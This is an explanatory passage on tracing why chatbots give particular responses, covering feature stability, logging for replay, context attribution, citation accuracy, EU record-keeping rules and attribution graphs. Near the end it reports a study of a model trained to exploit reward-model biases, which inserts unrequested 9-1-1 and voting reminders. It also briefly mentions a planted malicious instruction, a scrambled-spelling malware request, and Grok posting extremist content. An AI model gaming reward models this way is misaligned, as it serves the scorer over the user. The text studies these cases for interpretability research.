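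In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The autoencoders were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers counted two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between them was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. They then checked how often each feature of one autoencoder had a match in the others.

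About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another autoencoder. So if someone trains two autoencoders on the same GPT-2, about 4,100 of the first one's features will have no match in the second.

Suppose an analyst trains one autoencoder on Monday's chatbot and another on Tuesday's, and finds that 35% of Monday's features have disappeared. If the baseline for this chatbot is also 25%, the update can account for only about 10 percentage points of that loss, and reporting that it removed a third of the model's concepts would overstate its effect. The baseline varies by model and method, so the analyst has to measure it for the ones being used. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features in the same GPT-2 layer, but it reproduced the model's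 activity less accurately.

More training doesn't remove the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. These features tend to respond to rare surface details such as word fragments and punctuation, and removing them does much less damage than removing stable ones. But they aren't just noise, because although the individual directions differ between runs, together they cover much the same region of the model's activity. Similarly, two surveyors can map the same field using different directions, one measuring north and east and the other measuring along a fence and away from it.

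An analyst can compare whole regions or look only at stable features. Suppose a stable feature has at least a 95% chance of reappearing when the model has not changed. If three separately trained autoencoders on the new version all lack it, the probability that they all missed it by chance is at most 1 in 8,000. With about 8,500 stable features to check, this test could still produce about one false alarm.

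A feature with a convincing label still needs such a test. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the features were stable, yet automatic labelling could still give them descriptions that scored well. Circuits need a baseline too, because two sets of examples from the same task can give different circuits in a single checkpoint.

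### Whether an explanation needs the history

Some researchers think comparing finished versions starts too late. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes six research orientations. One is about how models learn, and another is about studying models across time to understand what causes their behaviour. Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the survey, argued in 2023 that a mechanism can be understood only through its development.

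Nobody designs a model's components. Training keeps whatever helped at the time, so a component may be essential early on and no longer needed later. Someone who sees only the final weights may notice that it does something recognisable and credit it with a purpose it no longer has. They may also miss a component that mattered. In the Pythia models, heads that supply the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", appeared at about the same time as the ability to complete a date range with a later year. The heads' behaviour then faded, but the ability remained. The connection between them is much easier to see in the earlier checkpoints than in the last one.

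Explaining a chatbot's response may not require its training history, because the response depends on the current weights. If two training runs ended with identical weights, the models would give the same probabilities for every prompt, however different their histories. Researchers can also test whether a component is merely left over from earlier training by disabling it and seeing whether anything changes. Pandere and colleagues used this test to confirm that the attention heads they had identified weigh the prompt against memory, without examining any intermediate checkpoints. Developers of commercial chatbots rarely publish such checkpoints, so if explanations required them, outsiders could explain almost nothing about these chatbots.

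Explaining a single response doesn't seem to require the model's training history, but that history can still help when disabling components gives an unclear result. If removing a component changes nothing, the component may be left over from earlier training and no longer used, or it may be one of two components that can each do the job alone. Earlier checkpoints might show which.

A model's history is more useful for judging whether an explanation will last, because a single checkpoint doesn't show which parts have been changing. The work on predicting circuits gives a rough idea of how much this history helps. Extending the shift seen in a short trial run raised the average overlap with the final circuit from 21% to 31%. Searching for the circuit again after the trial run, without extending the shift, left the overlap at 21%.

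### What to test again after an update

If only the system prompt, a memory or a retrieved document has changed, the model's weights and components are the same, so a finding about what an attention head can do should still hold. But the model's input is different, so any claim about how it handles a particular question has to be tested again.

Claims about how the supplied text affects a response are the first to check after the weights change. Instruction tuning cut the three models' reliance on a false sentence by 41 to 50 percentage points, even though the wording stayed the same. These claims are also among the easiest to check, because running the new version with and without the text may be enough.

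Detailed maps of components and connections are best treated as out of date, at least after narrow fine-tuning. An attention head's role in the old version is a reasonable first guess at its role after instruction tuning, and disabling the head in the new version will show whether the guess is right. A description of the general procedure is most likely to carry over, though the evidence comes from very simple tasks. A feature's label should carry over only if the feature was stable in the old version and appears again in the new one.

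Some explanations of a chatbot's responses refer to its training data or rewards, such as a document in the data or graders' preference for short answers. These facts remain true after later training, but later training can strengthen or weaken the habits that resulted. The effect of the earlier data or rewards on current responses therefore has to be estimated again.

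## Replaying a response and tracing it to what the chatbot was given

The most direct way to find out why a chatbot gave a response is to run the same version again on the same input, change one thing and see whether the response changes. If the kettle shop's customer complains in March about an answer from January, the shop can do this only if it saved everything the model received for that answer and the weights that processed it.

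### What to record

| Record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Different weights give different probabilities for the same text |
| System prompt | A small edit to the wording can change many responses |
| Memory | The software revises stored facts, so today's memory may not match January's |
| Retrieved documents | Somebody may have edited or deleted the page since, so a link is not enough |
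| Tool results | A search of the shop's orders may return something else today |
| Sampling settings | These control how the software picks a token from the model's probabilities |
| Seed | This number determines the sequence of random draws |

The main sampling setting is the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, a low one favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. Above zero, the choice also depends on the seed. With the earlier probabilities of 0.7 for "30" and 0.25 for "14", the software can draw a random number between 0 and 1, then pick "30" if it is below 0.7 and "14" if it is between 0.7 and 0.95. If the draw is 0.41, the chatbot outputs "30". A replay with the same seed draws 0.41 again.

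The simplest way to record the text is to save the complete prompt exactly as the model received it, including the earlier messages. This also preserves the order of the help pages, which matters if the model gives more weight to whichever page comes first. The log should also label where each part came from, because the person who can correct a help page often can't correct a memory.

Checkpoints take up much more space than text. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs two terabytes. A developer who released a new version of such a model every five hours would produce about 1,750 checkpoints a year, or 3.5 petabytes. Developers may therefore delete most old checkpoints, and nobody can replay a response once the checkpoint that produced it is gone.

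### Why a replay can still give different text

Even with all these records, a replay on a provider's shared servers may not give the same text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

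The kettle customer's probabilities can shift very slightly depending on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its long sums differently for large and small batches. These shifts are often blamed on the graphics chip doing many calculations at once and finishing them in an unpredictable order. But the calculations that produce a response usually add their numbers in a fixed order, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will give exactly the same results.

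Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, the model began to write that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other 8. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in their probabilities can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the text.

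The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 responses came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 responses, up from 26, though the researchers had put little effort into optimising it.

For many purposes, a developer can feed the recorded response back into the model one token at a time and read off the probability the model gives each token, instead of generating the response again. This needs no seed, and small rounding differences usually have little effect on the result. Tracing a response to the supplied text also starts with this step.

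### Removing a source and measuring the drop

Context attribution measures how far a response depended on each part, or source, of the supplied text, such as a document, a sentence or a single word. The basic method makes the same with-and-without comparison as before, but in log-probabilities. For a response $R$, a question $Q$ and supplied text $C$, the effect of source $s_i$ is

$$\text{effect}(s_i) = \log P(R \mid C, Q) - \log P(R \mid C \text{ without } s_i, Q).$$

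The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it can be very small. A 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. The natural logarithm of that probability, −44.6, is easier to work with. To examine one statement within a response, the analyst keeps the preceding text fixed and scores only that statement's tokens.

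In the kettle case, suppose the probability of "within 30 days" is as follows:

| Help pages in the prompt | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.7 | −0.36 |
| Current page only | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Last year's page only | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Neither | 0.3 | −1.20 |

Removing last year's page lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer, "30 days", from −0.36 to −2.30, so the page's effect is about 1.95. Removing the current page makes the wrong answer more likely, so that page's effect is −0.25. With neither page, the chatbot still says "30 days" three times in ten because of what it learned in training.

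Removing sources one at a time takes a run of the model for each source, which adds up when the prompt contains hundreds of sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a cheaper method. They delete a random half or so of the sources, calculate the probability of the original response, and repeat this with other random selections. They then fit a simple formula, called a linear surrogate, that predicts the results:

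$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and the fitted weight $w_i$ is that source's score. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must be between 0 and 1.

The formula fits the four kettle probabilities exactly, with $b = -0.85$ and weights of 3.04 for last year's page and −1.35 for the current one. Last year's page multiplies the odds of "30 days" by about 21, whether or not the current page is present.

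Usually only a few sources in a long prompt matter for a given statement, so the fitting procedure favours formulas in which most weights are zero. In one example with 98 sentences about Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to fit the formula. Across three sets of summarisation and question-answering tasks, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat the alternatives, including removing sources one at a time and choosing those most similar in meaning to the response. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

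### When two sources say the same thing

Removing one source at a time misses backup causes. Suppose an old FAQ entry also gives the 30-day limit, and the current page stays in the prompt throughout. The probability of "within 30 days" is 0.7 if the prompt also includes the FAQ entry, last year's page or both, and 0.1 if it includes neither. Removing either source alone has an effect of zero, but removing both has an effect of 1.95.

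Random deletions reveal the problem because some of them remove both sources. A linear surrogate fitted equally to all four combinations gives each source a weight of 1.52, so both show up as causes. But it predicts a probability of 0.52 after one source is removed, when the actual probability is 0.7. A shop that deleted last year's page because of this prediction would expect fewer wrong answers but get just as many as before.

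In the Antarctica example, by contrast, two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and removing both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects. An analyst can't tell in advance which situation applies, so it is worth removing the highest-scoring sources together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also did this as one measure of how well their method worked. After fixing the documents, the shop should ask the question again.

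### Making attribution cheaper

Even 32 extra runs per response is a lot for a busy chatbot. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to approximate the effect of removing each source with less computation. One uses a smaller model to discard sources that seem unimportant, so the larger model has fewer to test. Using an even smaller model or keeping fewer sources saves more time but makes the scores less faithful.

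Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use numbers that the model already calculates while it writes. For every token it generates, each attention head gives a weight to every earlier token, which determines how much information the head takes from it. Simply averaging these weights over all heads works well for some models and badly for others, because many heads are doing something unrelated to the answer. Their method, AT2, learns how much to trust each head:

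$$\text{score}(s_i) = \sum_h \theta_h A_h(s_i)$$

where $A_h(s_i)$ is the average attention that head $h$ gives to source $s_i$ during the response, and $\theta_h$ is the learned level of trust in that head. To learn these values, the researchers made 32 random deletions for each of 2,000 examples, which took about 64,000 runs of the model.

After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run. On tests with two small open models, the scores were about as accurate as those from a surrogate fitted separately to each response, which needs at least 32 runs. The method therefore saves time overall after roughly 2,000 responses. It also successfully traced a reasoning model's final answers to sentences in its written-out reasoning.

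However, the learned values apply to only one model, so a developer has to check them after each update to the weights and may have to learn them again. This is a modest amount of work if the chatbot changes every few months, but much more if it changes every few hours.

People outside the company usually can't see the probabilities. They can still estimate a document's effect by asking the question many times with and without it and counting the answers. A hundred tries each way would easily detect a fall from 70% to 10%, but detecting a difference of five percentage points would take many hundreds. Outsiders also can't use this method to test text they can't remove, such as the provider's system prompt.

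### Why printed citations are different

Many chatbots print links beside their claims. The model usually generates these citations in the same way as the rest of its text, or another program adds them afterwards. They are supposed to identify sources that support a claim. Context attribution instead identifies the sources that caused the chatbot to make the claim.

Suppose the kettle chatbot says "30 days" and links to the shop's current page. That page lists 14 days, so it neither supports the claim nor caused it. If the chatbot links to last year's page instead, the citation supports the claim and correctly identifies its cause, but the customer still gets the wrong answer. A model can also produce a claim from what it learned in training and then link to a page that happens to support it.

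Chatbots sometimes give links that do not work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten models and research agents on one set of questions and three models on another, which together produced more than 220,000 web addresses. It found that 3–13% of the addresses were hallucinated and that 5–18% did not open.

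A working link may still not support the claim beside it. *DeepTRACE*, an audit presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, splits answers into separate statements and compares the sources cited for each statement with those that support it. It finds that large fractions of the statements from systems including GPT-5, Perplexity and Gemini are not supported by the sources those systems list. Citation accuracy ranged from about 40% to 80% across systems, according to a news report, *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*. Everything PR's *The Citation Accuracy Crisis* reports a similar result from a Stanford-led study in 2025, in which the linked pages failed to support about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search. Newer models may do better, but these error rates are too high for anyone to treat a link as a record of where a claim came from.

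Attribution can still help to check claims. Llama-3-8B was substantially better at judging whether its answer was correct when Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave it only the sources that had most influenced the answer, rather than the whole context. If the page that caused "30 days" turned out to be about a different product, that would be a good reason to doubt the answer.

### The Grok incident of July 2025

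In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed this to instructions given to Grok, though users might reasonably have suspected retraining. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as saying that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly added "a set of deprecated instructions". These changed how Grok interpreted people's posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

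According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the outdated instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. xAI removed the old code and said it would publish the new system prompt.

Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* reports that the statement also says the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is fair if it means that xAI had not changed the weights and could fix the problem without changing them. But the weights still affected what happened, since a model with different training might have refused to imitate extremists when given the same instructions.

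xAI's explanation is easy to test in principle. Someone would run the July checkpoint on the same posts, with and without the old instructions, and compare the responses. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the checkpoint, so the public evidence for the explanation is largely xAI's word. The case also shows why a log should contain the full prompt that reached the model. The instructions came in through code that ran before the chatbot, so a saved copy of the intended system prompt might not have included them.

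### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release.

High-risk systems include those used in employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services, and AI built into certain regulated products. A chatbot that screens job applicants could well be covered, but one that answers questions about returning a kettle normally would not be.

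These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

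Article 12 doesn't specify most of what a log must contain. It sets a minimum list only for certain biometric systems, which must record, for example, when each use began and ended and which input produced a match. It doesn't mention seeds, system prompts or old checkpoints. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends going further by recording the data versions used and an identifier for each training run, so that engineers can reconstruct how a model was made. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion between people and the system about who is responsible for what.

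Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* also requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Developers must also take measures against any such feedback loops. A recruitment chatbot might save its own unfavourable notes about applicants from one university and then read those notes when it assesses the next applicant. If the log records which notes were in the prompt, an investigator can remove them and measure how much the assessment changes.

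## Tracing a response through the model's internal computation

Removing last year's help page shows that the answer "30 days" depended on it but doesn't show how the model got from the page to the answer. Researchers study this by examining activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. The best-known method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps between one prompt and one token of the response.

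### From activations to features

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Every layer reads a long list of numbers for that token, called the residual stream, and adds its own results to it. In its simplest form, a sparse autoencoder takes such a list, $x$, and rewrites it in terms of features:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

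ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so $f$ gives each feature a strength of zero or more, and $\hat{x}$ is the list rebuilt from those strengths. Training adjusts the autoencoder's own weights, $W$ and $b$, to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Because the autoencoder has far more features than the list has numbers, one feature can specialise in, say, Texas and stay at zero on almost all other text.

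A sparse autoencoder shows which concepts are active at one point in the model, but not what the model does with them. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce activations, whereas a transcoder learns to imitate one of the model's MLPs. The transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, so researchers can replace the MLP with it and follow the computation through readable features.

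Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ contains the feature strengths at that layer, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero.

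This design makes the diagrams shorter. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter diagram is easier to read, but it leaves out the repeated steps if the real model goes through them.

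The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. On average, about 235 were active for each token, and they missed about 22% of the activity they were meant to reproduce. In a smaller 18-layer research model, the researchers replaced the MLPs with a transcoder, and the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, which made the test harder than ordinary text would be.

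### Labelling the features

Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most and checking which output tokens it makes more likely. Features in early layers mostly respond to particular words, and many in late layers promote particular outputs, such as "Austin". Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and take more work to label.

Mistakes in interpreting features are common even in easy cases. There are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers below 100, so Ameisen and colleagues could check each addition feature on all of them. A feature they had taken for "the sum ends in 5" actually responded to pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9. They point out that shades of refusal must be much harder to tell apart, since nobody can list all the relevant cases.

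Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. *ADAG* (2026) automates the labeling and checks the results. One language model drafts several descriptions of a group of features from their measured effects on a set of texts. A model then predicts those effects from each description and the same texts, without the measurements, and the pipeline keeps the description that predicts best. This tests more than whether a description sounds right, but only for the texts in the set.

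### Building and pruning the graph

A replacement model that picks a different token from the original model half the time can't explain a particular response, so the researchers correct it for the specific prompt. At each step, they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between positions, at their values from the original run. The corrected model exactly reproduces the original output for that prompt.

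The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. An arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Because attention is fixed, the contributions simply add up. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 3 from Texas features, 1.5 from features for naming a capital and −0.5 from everything else. Its total input is 4, and the graph predicts that this would fall to 1 without the Texas features.

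Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To decide what to keep, the researchers ignore the signs and convert the arrows into each node to shares that add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the sum over all its paths to the output. If Dallas features supply 0.5 of the input to the Texas features, which supply 0.4 of the input to "Austin", that path counts for 0.2. A direct arrow from Dallas to "Austin" worth 0.1 brings the total influence to 0.3. With the shares in a matrix $A$, one formula covers every path:

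$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning removes the nodes and arrows with the least influence. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report the following results:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens that are still in the graph. Finally, the researchers group features that do the same job on this prompt. For example, they can group three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts if only the initial D matters.

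### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it prompts including "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data, or it might first get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

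In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate other features that promote the names of capitals in general. Both these and the Texas features raise the probability of "Austin", directly and by activating features that promote it. The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route through Texas.

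These findings describe the replacement model, so the researchers tested them in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself by changing its activations. They settled the labels and groups before measuring any effects, then suppressed one group at a time by setting its activity to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and those for "Austin", but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals in general. The model then gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the group for capitals made the model give words that were not capitals.

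Swapping features is a more demanding test, because suppression might make an answer wrong just by damaging the model. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce the capital of the state they had swapped in. Other swaps worked too, though replacing Texas with something other than a US state required a stronger intervention.

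Some agreement between a graph and such a test is guaranteed, because the method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which forces direct effects before that layer to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. Test results can also match the graph only roughly. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model 36 + 59 and suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

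In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the change measured in the second feature when the first was removed. When they disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the results were fairly similar one layer later but diverged much more after several layers. A long chain of steps in a graph therefore needs more testing than a short one.

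### What a graph leaves out

Error terms have no arrows leading into them and no readable meaning, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues found a severe case when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. The features behind the refusal were visible, but the researchers could not trace what had activated them.

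Fixing the attention patterns leaves out a different part of the computation. A graph can show that information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved that information instead of something else. When the researchers asked the model which year the Second World War ended and gave it three options, it correctly chose B. The graph traced "B" to the letter beside the right option but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. A graph of the kettle chatbot's answer would probably have the same limitation. It might show "30" moving from last year's page to the answer, but not why the model favoured that page over the current one, because that reason would lie in the attention patterns.

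Graphs also omit inactive features, even though a model can give a response because a feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default. Features for familiar names suppress them, so the model answers questions about Michael Jordan but declines questions about Michael Batkin, an invented person. To explain a made-up answer, an analyst has to find the suppressed features by comparing prompts and work out why they were inactive.

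Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For the successful graphs, they write that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours, before any follow-up tests. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the effort at a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph also covers only one output token, so a researcher studying a 200-token response has 200 tokens to choose from.

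### Tools for making graphs

At first, only developers with their own transcoders could make these graphs. In May 2025 Anthropic released a free library, developed by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, for models with public weights. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, the library builds the graph, displays it for annotation and lets the user set features to any value to test the result. The website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version and has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups. For models without transcoders, *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training cross-layer ones.

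Long prompts are still hard to trace. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which tries to determine from graphs whether code written by a model is correct, uses Gemma-2-2B on a single graphics chip. It keeps at most 8,192 features per graph and skips prompts longer than 550 characters, a limit that two help pages and a customer's question would easily exceed.

Most of the human time goes into interpreting the graph. The study of vision-language models still relied on human experts to derive the final circuit. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model group the features and compares its annotations with 15 graphs annotated by people. It reports useful annotations, but only for one model and a limited set of tasks. Its method also ignores which layer and word each feature belongs to and how the features affect one another, which a human analyst would consider.

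### Whether another analyst would find the same circuit

Even with an unchanged model, the circuit an analyst reports depends on choices such as the pruning threshold. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, measured how much this matters. The method builds one attribution graph for a prompt, prunes it with several different settings, and gives each connection $e$ a stability score

$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of settings that keep } e}{\text{number of settings}}.$$

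Connections with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. Other connections kept under at least half of the settings count as possible alternatives, and the rest count as noise. The extra work adds only 5.5% to the computing time.

Parekh used nine settings on 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B, all short questions on topics such as capitals and arithmetic. The overlap $J$ between two circuits for the same prompt averaged 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama, so two circuits of equal size would typically share only about half of their connections. Parekh deliberately chose very different settings, some keeping few nodes but many connections and others the reverse, so two analysts using similar settings should agree more. Still, a claim based on a single connection in one pruned graph is not very secure.

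The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than all the circuits for a prompt combined, and kept 81% of the total connection weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. But on 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts, the consensus circuit did no better than a random selection of the same size.

A causal test gives better evidence. Parekh took the activity of the consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer, inserted it into the original prompt, and measured how far the output moved towards the other answer. Over 20 prompts the average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes in any of the circuits. The consensus nodes therefore matter, but they produce little more than half the shift that all the circuit nodes do. Stability is an imperfect guide to importance. In a separate analysis with three settings, a connection's score had a rank correlation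 of only 0.29 with the effect of removing it. Every setting also starts from the same graph, so the consensus lacks any step that the graph misses because of an error term.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with circuits for a general task or concept, which researchers find from a set of examples. Because such a circuit can vary with the choice of examples, their method deletes each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs an existing circuit-finding program on what is left, and repeats this many times. A component that appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs is certified as part of the circuit. One that is absent from more than that share is certified as outside it, and the method makes no decision about the others. With a chosen level of statistical confidence, the decision on a certified component will stay the same if someone adds, removes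 or replaces up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

examples. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 5. The reason is that a run can't be affected by altered examples if it has deleted them. The probability that a run deletes all five is $0.9^5$, or 0.59, so at most 41% of the runs could change. A component with 95% of the votes would keep at least 54%, still a majority. The price is that each run sees only about a tenth of the examples.

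The researchers tested the method on image classifiers and on GPT-2. The certified circuit for "African crocodile" kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped some that respond to birds, which were presumably included at first because birds appeared in the photographs. On unfamiliar kinds of images, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. In GPT-2, they used up to 80% fewer connections for the same or better accuracy on tasks such as naming who received something. These figures are the best cases, and the language tests used one small model.

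A certificate shows that a circuit is stable, but not that it is correct, since a program that returned the same wrong circuit for every set of examples would easily pass. Neither method tests whether a circuit survives further training, which requires comparing checkpoints.

### How much of a response a graph explains

The case for attribution graphs is that some responses have causes nobody could have guessed from the text. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score responses during reinforcement learning. Reward models supposedly gave higher scores to responses that advised calling the emergency number whenever the law came up. The model's training data described this bias, but the model was never directly trained to act on it. When a user asked for top law schools, it listed five and then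 added a reminder to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime.

Using the graph, the researchers traced the reminder about 9-1-1 to features for reward-model biases. The ordinary chat format was enough to activate these features. In 50 responses sampled from that point, 42% mentioned 9-1-1 and 56% urged the user to vote, another of the biases. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the figures fell to 6% and 0%. Removing parts of the prompt would not have uncovered this, because the question contained nothing about emergencies or voting.

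Lindsey and colleagues say their examples are a biased sample of cases where the method worked, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. It is also hard to tell whether two responses share a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A graph for one response may therefore reveal little about the next. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

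Positive findings from these graphs deserve much more trust than negative ones. The swap from Texas to California is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku used a Texas step on that prompt. If an analyst looks for a step and doesn't find it, it may be in an error term or an attention pattern. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a safety audit would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. For the kettle shop, a graph wouldn't be worth the hours of work, because running the model with and without last year's page answers the practical question. The work is easier to justify for a response like the law-school one, when nothing in the supplied text accounts for it.

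### A dashboard of what the model infers about its user

Some questions about a response concern a single internal variable and can be answered without a graph. In 2023 the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, then switched to feminine forms when she suggested a dress. She and Martin Wattenberg wondered whether the model represented the user's gender internally. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) describes TalkTuner, a prototype dashboard that their Harvard lab later built and that runs on Meta's LLaMA model.

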